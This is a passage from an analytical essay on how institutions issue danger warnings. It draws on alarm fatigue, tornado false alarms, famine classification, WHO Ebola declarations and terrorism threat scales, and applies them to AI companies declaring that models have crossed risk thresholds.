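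More recently, Samuel Justin Sinclair and colleagues compared the Doomsday Clock's settings with American death rates in a 2025 Bulletin article. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), they found that deaths from suicide, substance disorders and unintentional injuries tended to be higher when the hand was closer to midnight. Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* quotes Sinclair calling the study "a first step, with the inherent limitations thereof". One serious limitation is that two series that both follow a long trend will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. The hand has mostly moved towards midnight since 1991, and drug deaths have risen over much of the same period for reasons such as the spread of opioids.

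Both studies use the Clock as a sign of how dangerous the times were, and neither shows what people do when they hear that the hand has moved. Psychologists have also studied nuclear danger less since the Cold War. A review of 256 papers, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, found that psychological work was concentrated in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that political scientists have led the recent revival.

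### What carries over to declarations about AI

Most fear-appeal experiments test one message about a health choice that the reader controls. Most readers of an AI warning have much less control, because they can't inspect a model or stop a training run. They can vote, protest or write to a politician, but these work only if many others do the same. Efficacy is therefore probably low for most of the public, and frightening them further may do little good.

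It is less clear which kind of inaction AI warnings produce. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI below many other problems. They may feel that the threat is too remote to matter, as with radon, or too overwhelming to think about, as with nuclear fallout. In Witte's model, people who feel unaffected need to hear more about the threat, while people who feel helpless need to hear what they can do. A survey that measured perceived threat and efficacy separately would show which group is larger.

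Legislators, regulators and engineers have much more power to act than ordinary readers do. A declaration that a model has crossed a danger threshold can be useful to them even if it would only depress an ordinary reader, particularly if it specifies what they should do. OpenAI's announcement about Astra may have reassured ordinary readers, but it gave them no reason to act.

Under the extended parallel process model, an institution may also have an unselfish reason to say that a threshold is near rather than crossed. "Nearly there" implies that people still have time to act. If the audience takes "crossed" to mean "too late", the declaration could weaken people's belief that they can do anything about the danger and lead them to give up. An honest institution that cares only about prevention might therefore hold back a declaration. This reason is weak for a company threshold, which is meant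 to be crossed before any harm occurs, so the company can explain that there is still time and say what should happen next.

The experiments described here compare frightening messages with milder ones, not "near" with "crossed", so this remains a guess. Researchers could test it by giving people the same facts about an AI model and varying only whether the company says the threshold is near or crossed and whether it names a step readers can take. They could then count how many people write to a representative. If "crossed" discourages people only when the message names no step, an institution could avoid this by naming one, and fear of causing despair would be a poor reason to delay a declaration.

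## What repeated warnings do to an audience

Most fear-appeal experiments test a single message, but warnings about AI continue for years, and the institutions that issue them have reason to worry that people will stop listening. Karnofsky, for example, expected many people to treat an early pause by Anthropic as crying wolf. People stop listening for at least three reasons, and an institution that confuses them may protect itself against the wrong one.

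Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response after exposure to many alarms, most of which need no action. It can occur even if every alarm is technically accurate. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust or response caused by earlier false alarms, and in principle one memorable one could produce it. Dulling occurs when people get used to a warning that stays high while nothing happens, as the US colour-coded terrorism scale did for years. It doesn't require a large number of alarms or a false one.

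Repeatedly warning that a threshold is "near" would mainly dull the audience's response. One clock setting a year, or a company report every few months, is too infrequent to overwhelm anyone, although the total number of AI warnings from all sources might. Such a warning also rarely becomes a false alarm, because "near" is so hard to prove wrong. An institution that says "near" to protect its credibility therefore avoids the cry-wolf effect but risks dulling its audience. Researchers know much more about alarm fatigue and false alarms than about dulling.

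### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or other vital signs leave a set range. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) describes a study that filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each patient's room. Reviewers then judged which alarms had led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward met that standard.

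The researchers also timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Intensive care: median | Ward: modelled response | Ward: median | Ward: time to answer three-quarters of alarms |
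|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The ward's median response time was not higher after 80 alarms than after a few, but after 80, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or more. Fatigue on the ward seems to have caused occasional very long delays rather than slower responses overall.

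Nurses might also have been slower because they correctly inferred that the next alarm was unlikely to matter. A patient who has set off 80 pointless alarms in an afternoon will probably set off another pointless one. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, and either could explain part of the delay.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.3 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for instance) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more per visit would cut acceptance roughly in half. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every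 five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and could hardly accept fewer. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the alerts were so useless that staff didn't rely on them and therefore had no fatigue. Many people may likewise never have relied on AI warnings enough to tire of them.

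People can respond quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are constant. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals, two of which averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. By the study's estimates, another 120 alarms an hour would add about one second to high-severity responses and 25 seconds to low-severity ones. Bedside staff, unlike the public, are paid to respond, but the result suggests that people can tire of minor warnings and still react quickly to a level they have learned to take seriously.

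### False alarms about tornadoes

Writers on the cry-wolf effect often cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who studied false alarms in the 1980s. Several later laboratory studies, which LeClerc (2014) reviews in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, found that people respond more slowly to alarms that are often wrong. In some experiments, people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real, so if a quarter were real, they acted on about a quarter. This is a poor strategy when the danger is serious. If ignoring a real danger is 20 times as harmful as responding to an alarm, people should respond to any alarm with more than a 5% chance of being real. Someone who responds to a random quarter of them will ignore three out of four real dangers.

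Laboratory results are mixed, however. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable, and earlier driving studies conflict on whether more false alarms reduce compliance.

Tornadoes offer a large natural test of how repeated warnings affect people, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after allowing for how strong the tornadoes were, how common they were and how much notice people had. But they did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

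For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done in response to 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, all within about the past month. Their estimates imply that the odds of someone taking protective action fell by about 18% with every ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio. Yet few people seemed to know the ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. People's perceptions of how often false alarms occurred did not predict whether they took protective action.

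Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the expected effect. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, who on average estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39% when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the estimated and true ratios was almost zero. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones.

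Neither study supports the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice how often the forecasters are wrong and stop trusting them. People have good reason not to notice, because the National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false. It also counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect, even if a violent storm arrives, and many residents would regard that warning as correct or nearly so.

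The studies disagree about whether actual false alarms change behaviour. Lim and colleagues' sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Within their margin of error, the odds of acting fall by at most about 6% for each ten-point increase in the false-alarm ratio, a third of the fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated. Someone who has sheltered in the bathroom five times for nothing might hesitate the sixth time without deciding that forecasters are unreliable, which would explain how actual false alarms could matter when perceived ones don't. But Trainor and colleagues' 804 respondents came from only 17 counties, each with a single ratio, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Lim and colleagues covered many more counties but relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, which may have been years old.

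A modest cry-wolf effect fits the tornado evidence best. The effect may be much stronger where everybody can tell that the alarm was false. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of Carnation, a Washington State town with a history of false alarms, describes driving to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounds and finding that "nobody's coming up".

People also distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true and 35% described a warning given without good cause, which a few called a lie. Lim and colleagues' respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, but no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. These stated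 intentions are weak evidence, but they give little sign that people are about to stop heeding warnings.

American forecasters have nevertheless acted on their fear of crying wolf. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they adopted "a higher threshold for warning", so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change because of his findings on casualties. Lim and colleagues instead recommend that undecided forecasters issue the warning.

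### Fewer false alarms or stated probabilities

A forecaster who wants to keep an audience's trust can warn less often, or say how likely the danger is and let people decide. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two approaches in an experiment that LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. In it, 354 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

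A computer advised most of the students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing. The table omits how closely each group followed the advice. The numbers of missed freezes are calculated from LeClerc's counts.

| Computer advises salting at | False alarms | Missed freezes, out of 18 | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability | Trust out of 6, advice only | Trust out of 6, advice and probability |
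|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least, which is a cry-wolf effect. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, made no statistically significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Stating the probability helped much more. At the 20% threshold, it saved students $59 a night, almost half the gap between their average cost and the lowest achievable cost of $920. They also followed the advice more often. Even the group with the most false alarms did better with probabilities than any group did without them.

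The group with the highest trust received advice that missed 11 of the 18 freezes. An institution that raises its threshold to look more reliable may therefore gain trust while giving its audience worse warnings.

Probabilities can also mislead. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Society's cut-off in the decision model was only 5%, so a company that announced a 10% chance that its AI model was catastrophically dangerous might reassure people who should be alarmed.

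One remedy is to compare the risk with its usual level. LeClerc cites an estimate that about 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, a small share but well above the 0.22% of non-smokers who do. This method can make people too cautious, though, and new AI capabilities have no usual level of risk to compare with. AI companies also have very little to check their probabilities against, whereas weather forecasters have thousands of past nights. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that admitting doubt loses trust. Anthropic could probably have published the doubts it held privately in August 2026 about the research threshold without losing credibility.

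### A warning that stays high

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians become less responsive to reminders as they get used to them, following six new reminders for at least six months each. If so, acceptance should have peaked early and fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But the researchers also cite a trial in which doctors' responses to a new alert about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

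According to Black and Ashley (2011), tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but deaths were higher with longer notice than with no warning. One possible reason is that people decide the warning was false if no tornado appears soon. Another is that the most violent storms are the easiest to forecast early. If the first explanation is right, people set their own time limit on a warning, but these findings don't show how long that limit would be for a danger that develops over years.

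Repeating a warning may do little for people who have already dismissed it. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians rejected 88% of repeat reminders about a patient when they had rejected the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some of these rejections were surely correct, since the patient may not have needed the recommended vaccine. But an institution that has said for ten years that a threshold is near should not expect another such warning to persuade people who ignored the earlier ones.

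An attentive listener also learns very little from a permanent warning. Suppose a listener puts the chance that a serious danger is close at 20%, and an institution says "near" in 95% of the years when the danger is close and 80% of the years when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, hearing "near" raises the listener's estimate only to about 23%. If the institution said it in 10% of the safer years instead, the estimate would rise to about 70%. A listener who pays little attention to the more common warning does so because it contains little information, not because of fatigue.

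### The price of a false alarm

A stronger cry-wolf effect raises F, the loss from a false alarm in the decision model. If a false declaration makes people 5% less likely to act on the next warning, and there is a 50% chance of a real danger later, then with society's loss from a miss set at 100, F is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, close to the 3 used in the model. If the effect were four times as strong, F would be 10 and society's cut-off would rise from 5% to (2 + 10)/(100 + 10), or about 11%. Even an effect that strong wouldn't justify waiting until a danger was more likely than not.

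An institution can also lose trust by staying silent. Lim and colleagues describe a survey by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 1976 evacuation in the Caribbean with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. No major eruption followed the evacuation, but later observers judged it justified, while the failures to warn brought lasting criticism. AI companies may escape more of this criticism than volcanologists do, because their failures to warn are harder to prove.

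A false alarm about AI may do more damage than one about a tornado. Many people doubt that AI could be catastrophic, and a false alarm would seem to prove them right, whereas no one doubts that tornadoes exist. Halting a valuable model also costs far more than an hour in a shelter, and people probably forgive expensive mistakes less readily. Rivals and political opponents would keep reminding the public of the error.

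There have been few clear false alarms about AI to test this. Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out a danger could be true even if the model was harmless, and restricting a model leaves its danger untested. People may therefore judge a declaration more by whether it seemed reasonable at the time than by what happens next. LeClerc cites research that people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause, which would favour a company that published its evidence.

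On the present evidence, institutions that hold back a top-level declaration for fear of crying wolf probably overestimate the risk to their credibility. The forecasters and nurses in these studies used systems in which most alarms were false or needed no action. A company that had made two or three declarations in several years, one of them mistaken, would be far from those conditions.

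## Public bodies that do declare the highest level

Public bodies have declared famines, international health emergencies and imminent terrorist attacks many times, so institutions that issue warnings do sometimes declare the highest level. Some declarations came within days of the evidence, while others took months. In one of the slow cases, journalists obtained emails in which officials argued for waiting. Karnofsky provided no such documents with his account of the pressure at Anthropic.

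### Famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, governments and aid groups use to grade hunger in five phases, from minimal to famine. In Phase 4, called emergency, between 15% and 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished and one or two people in every 10,000 die each day, according to USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022). An area reaches Phase 5, famine, when

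- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food,
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a city of 500,000 people, the last criterion means 100 deaths a day. International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025) explains that clear evidence on two of the three criteria can be enough. When the data fall short of the standard for a classification but still point to famine, analysts can use the label "Famine Likely", according to FEWS NET (2024), a US government-funded famine forecasting service.

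A team of analysts from many organisations, often led by the government, first assesses a country. If the team finds a famine or a potential one, the Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside experts, confirms or rejects the finding. The IPC (2024) says this step is meant to ensure technical rigour and neutrality. Wikipedia's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification* adds that the experts have no ties to national governments and that aid programmes in the EU, the UK, Canada and Germany fund the committee's work. The experts don't have to pay for food or end a war, so in the decision model their K, the cost of declaring, is low.

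The IPC classifies famines, but governments and bodies such as the UN officially declare them based on its findings (Kekatos, 2025, *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*). But the findings are public, so a government that refuses to declare a famine can't easily hide what the committee concluded.

The IPC (2024) lists famine classifications in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. In Sudan, the IPC first identified famine in August 2024 in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in Darfur, and later in other parts of the country. In August 2025 it confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. According to the Food Security Cluster (2025), a group that coordinates food aid, more than half a million people in the Gaza Strip were by then facing starvation, destitution and death.

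### Missing data and political pressure

Exact criteria are of little use when nobody can collect the figures. In the IPC Famine Review Committee's report (2025), analysts classified North Gaza as Phase 4, one level below famine. Yet the IPC estimated, despite limited data, that conditions there were at least as severe as in Gaza Governorate. An army or government can therefore prevent a famine classification by keeping surveyors out of an area, even if it does nothing to relieve hunger there. After the Gaza announcement, an official of the UN's World Food Programme appealed to the world to "safeguard information systems", as quoted in Global Issues' *IPC Officially Declares Famine; More than Half a Million Starving in Gaza* (2025).

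Governments have also attacked the findings themselves. In 2021 the IPC estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Tigray, a region of Ethiopia, were in Phase 5 conditions. Ethiopia's government rejected the analysis, and because of the war, there was too little data to determine whether the region had crossed the threshold for famine. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, but the committee still reported shortly afterward that famine had spread.

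Israel rejected the Gaza classification and accused the IPC of halving its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The IPC replied that 15% was its established threshold for a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm. Health workers can use this measurement when they can't weigh and measure everyone. The IPC's case was stronger because it had used the arm measurement before. A body that publishes its criteria in advance can answer this kind of accusation by pointing to them.

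Pressure from a funder may be harder to resist. In December 2024 FEWS NET warned of famine in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel criticised its population figures, and FEWS NET withdrew the warning after the US government, its main funder, asked for a retraction. The withdrawal may have been justified, because the number of people left in the area was uncertain, but it is uncomfortable that the request came from a funder.

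The Gaza classification followed the committee's fifth review of the territory, according to The Jewish Independent. In March 2024 the committee had projected that famine was imminent in the north, and in June it found that the available evidence did not show a famine. The projection exposed it to accusations of raising a false alarm, but it still declared the highest phase 14 months after the June finding.

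The more serious weakness of the famine threshold is that many people have to die before an area crosses it. Aid agencies often point out that about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths in Somalia's famine came before the declaration of July 2011. The IPC therefore also warns of a "risk of famine", its equivalent of saying that a threshold is near. It has done so for Sudan throughout 2026. WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) gave such a warning in May, and allAfrica (2026) carried another in October, as conflict, drought and a shortage of aid made conditions worse. Schoenthaler's *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (2026) reports that two UN agencies said in late November that hunger would worsen in 16 places over the next six months.

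These warnings come with figures that outsiders can compare with a threshold, unlike the Doomsday Clock's settings. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reports that surveys since January found "Critical" malnutrition across much of Darfur, which on the IPC's malnutrition scale means at least 15% but less than 30%. The IPC can also lower its warnings. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) says that the risk of famine among displaced people in the Baidoa area has receded since September.

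### The Ebola emergency of 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, which bind its member states, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria is numerical. The Director-General decides, normally after hearing from a committee of experts. Until 2025, the WHO had only one level of emergency to declare.

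WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and didn't declare an emergency until 8 August. *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015) reported on internal messages from the months in between. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote that staff were seeing only "the tip of an iceberg". On 4 June a colleague told Sylvie Briand, the head of WHO's pandemic department, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand answered the next day that this wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. A memo to the Director-General on 10 June warned that a declaration, or even a committee meeting about one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

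WHO officials worried that declaring an emergency would hurt the affected countries' economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Guinea made the decision harder by sharing only confirmed cases, which one WHO expert thought was meant to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry. Nearly 1,000 people had died by the time WHO declared the emergency. The death toll passed 10,000 within a year after the outbreak was first announced.

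WHO denied that politics had influenced its decision, according to CTV News. But the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent review requested by WHO's own governing board, called the delays "significant and unjustifiable" and listed concerns about challenging governments among the causes. It also blamed poor data, WHO's slow decision-making, the lack of any intermediate warning level, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Fear of a second supposed false alarm therefore seems to have contributed to the delay, although the panel didn't say how much.

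WHO also depends on governments for money. Less than a quarter of its budget came from fixed membership dues. The rest was voluntary, and donors restricted most of it to purposes they chose. This may have encouraged a deferential culture. But Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were not major donors, so fear of losing funds can't directly explain why WHO was reluctant to offend them.

Briand's argument had some merit. She told Cheng and Satter that for a developing country, a declaration is "sort of a death warrant you're signing". After the declaration, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had recommended, which damaged the affected economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. In the decision model, even an official who cared only about the public would have to include these losses in K. However, the United States, Britain, France, China and Cuba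 sent or promised substantial help after the declaration. The worsening epidemic would probably have brought some of that help anyway, but the officials who wanted to wait seem to have given too little weight to the harm that waiting could do.

### Three refusals, then a declaration in two days

A second large Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. WHO's committee advised against declaring an emergency in October, as CIDRAP's *WHO experts* recounts, and again the following April. It met for a third time in June 2019, after the virus had killed 1,411 people and reached Uganda.

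The transcript of WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019) gives the committee's reasons for its third refusal. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that there was a risk of international spread, but the committee believed that formal recommendations from WHO would not improve the response. He explained that the only real consequences of a declaration are that WHO may share information without the affected country's consent and may issue temporary recommendations. The countries involved were already open about their cases and following WHO's advice, so the committee saw "nothing to be gained" from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might respond by closing borders and stopping flights.

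This is a sensible comparison of costs and benefits, but the test in the regulations is whether an event may require a coordinated international response, not whether calling it an emergency would help. At the same press conference, the committee urged the world to provide more money and neighbouring countries to improve their preparations, which suggests that the outbreak did require such a response. The refusal in June 2019 is therefore a fairly clear case of under-declaration, even though the committee's motives seem to have been good.

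When a journalist suggested using a declaration to raise funds, Aavitsland replied that this would be a misuse of the instrument. Asked whether anyone had favoured declaring, he said that the committee didn't vote and had agreed on its statement collectively. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close a decision was or whether a committee is moving towards a declaration.

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 17 July, after the virus reached Goma, a city of two million people. By then more than 1,600 people had died (Cheng and Keaten, 2019). Tedros said he knew of no donor that had withheld money for lack of a declaration, but that "if that was the excuse, it can no longer be used", according to Devex. The declaration's effect is unclear. Devex later reported that some people doubted it had made a difference, and the committee's chair said that cases had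 started falling before July. WHO ended the emergency on 26 June 2020 (WHO, *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*).

The 2015 panel had recommended a new level below a full emergency so that WHO could warn earlier. Governments eventually added a level above it instead. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets further conditions, including wide geographical spread or a high risk of it. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) mentions a threat to the capacity of health systems as another condition. The new rules took effect on 19 September 2025.

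In May 2026, WHO acted much faster. Laboratory tests confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, and his committee met two days later and agreed. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee, according to the WHO (2026) transcript of his remarks.

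| Ebola outbreak | Time from announcement to emergency declaration | Reported deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014 | 138 days | Nearly 1,000 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–19 | More than 11 months | More than 1,600 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, 2026 | 2 days | About 80, nearly all suspected cases |

WHO also treated uncertainty differently in 2026 than in 2014, when poor data had been one reason for waiting. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had only eight confirmed cases, but WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reported that eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than anyone had detected.

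The new level may have made the old one easier to declare. Aavitsland had feared that people would mistake an emergency declaration for news of a global emergency. In 2026 WHO could prevent that misunderstanding by stating, in the same sentence, that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. But other explanations are also plausible. WHO had faced years of criticism for acting too slowly, the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, two cases had already appeared in Uganda's capital, and both governments cooperated. Tedros had also acted without his committee's agreement before, declaring an emergency over mpox in July 2022 although its members were divided.

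### Two terrorism scales

The UK grades the threat of terrorism as low, moderate, substantial, severe or critical. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence and police analysts, sets the level for international terrorism independently of ministers. It uses judgement rather than a formula. "Critical" now means that an attack is highly likely in the near future.

The UK has published its threat level since August 2006. The centre raised it to critical four times between then and 2017:

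| Raised to critical | Reason | Lowered to severe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2006 | Plot to blow up transatlantic flights | 14 August |
| 30 June 2007 | Attack on Glasgow Airport after attempted car bombings in London | 4 July |
| 23 May 2017 | Bombing at Manchester Arena | 27 May |
| 15 September 2017 | Bombing on a train at Parsons Green, London | 17 September |

In each case the analysts had a specific reason to raise the level, such as the possibility that accomplices were still free, and could lower it once the police had made progress. The centre also risked little embarrassment, because an attack or a wave of arrests had already alarmed the public. These declarations show that analysts can raise the level to the top and lower it again quickly, but they are weaker evidence of whether the centre would declare a danger that nobody else could see.

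Declaring the critical level costs money. After the Manchester bombing, the government sent soldiers to guard important sites so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. The analysts who set the threat level didn't have to supply the soldiers or pay for the overtime.

The United States introduced a five-colour scale in March 2002, rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The Secretary of Homeland Security chose the colour after consulting other senior officials. Federal agencies had to match their protective measures to it, while states and cities could decide how to respond and generally had to cover their own costs. The department used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from the UK during the same transatlantic plot. It lowered the level for those flights to orange after three days.

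The main problem was that officials never lowered the national level to blue or green in the system's nine years. They also kept the level for air travel at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. Officials would have been blamed for lowering a level shortly before an attack, but hardly criticised for leaving it unchanged. Doing nothing was always the easiest choice because a level had no expiry date to force a decision.

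The decision also belonged to a politician. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later wrote that other cabinet members had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether politics was involved. He didn't raise it. Officials can evidently be pressed to declare a danger as well as to avoid declaring one.

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" one warns of a threat that is also specific and close. Each alert expires on a stated date unless the department extends it, so the level no longer stays up if the department does nothing.

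Even after the change, the department set the threshold for an alert so high that it issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a lower tier, called a bulletin, to describe general trends. It then issued a series of bulletins, often with little or no gap between them. An expiry date makes officials reconsider a warning, but they can still renew it by habit.

### Which features go with prompt declaration

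| Warning system | Who decides | Who bears the main costs | Numerical criteria | How the level comes down | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine classification | Outside experts confirm; governments or the UN declare | Aid donors; governments and armies that receive the blame | Yes | A new analysis | Nothing binding |
| WHO emergency | The Director-General, usually after expert advice | Affected countries, through lost trade and travel | No | The Director-General ends the emergency | WHO may issue advice and share information |
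| UK threat level | Intelligence and police analysts | Police, armed forces and owners of likely targets | No | Analysts lower it, sometimes within days | Nothing for the public |
| US colour scale, 2002–2011 | A cabinet secretary | Federal agencies, states and cities | No | The secretary lowers it, but never did so below yellow | Protective measures by federal agencies |
| US alerts since 2011 | A cabinet secretary | Much the same | No | Expires unless extended | Nothing binding |

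The fastest declarations came from people who had little to lose personally and could easily reverse the decision. The UK's analysts meet both conditions. In 2026 WHO came closer to meeting them than it had in 2014, because the affected governments were cooperating and a declaration no longer meant using the top level. The decision model predicts that both conditions make declaring easier.

Public bodies also seem more likely to declare the highest level when they are independent of the people a declaration would hurt. The Famine Review Committee published its findings on Sudan and Gaza over the objections of the governments concerned, while WHO spent months trying not to offend Guinea. But independence is not enough without access to data, as North Gaza shows.

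In these cases, bodies with numerical criteria don't declare faster. Famine declarations have the most exact criteria but are among the latest, because investigators need time and access to count deaths. The UK's analysts have no numerical criteria and act within hours. Numerical criteria are more useful for defending a declaration afterwards and for showing when a body has ignored its own rules. If WHO's criteria had been numerical, its committee would have found it harder to base its June 2019 refusal on whether a declaration would help.

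None of the systems imposes a very burdensome duty on the body that declares. This may be part of the reason these bodies declare at all, but the examples can't show what would happen if they had such a duty.

These few examples can't establish which features cause prompt declaration. The bodies were chosen because they have used a high level, which leaves out similar bodies that never have. Each body also combines several features, so their separate effects are hard to identify. Five features that could each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and the table covers at most five. The dangers also differ in how easily they can be detected, since a bombing is obvious at once, while a famine develops over months in places that surveyors may not be able to reach.

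Comparing WHO with itself at different times is more informative, because its basic criteria for an emergency stayed the same while the delay fell from months to two days. Several things still changed at once, but the comparison suggests that the people in charge, their recent experience and the cooperation of governments matter a lot, and that copying an institution's formal rules might not reproduce its behaviour.

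### Where AI companies differ

These public bodies divide tasks that an AI company often performs alone. Surveyors measure malnutrition, outside experts judge the result, and donors pay for the response. OpenAI, by contrast, tested Astra, decided that it was Critical, chose the safeguards and paid for the delay. It still moved from "cannot rule out" to a formal rating in 25 days, much faster than WHO acted in 2014 or 2019. A company can therefore make a declaration promptly even when it pays for the consequences, at least when it has other reasons to do the work.

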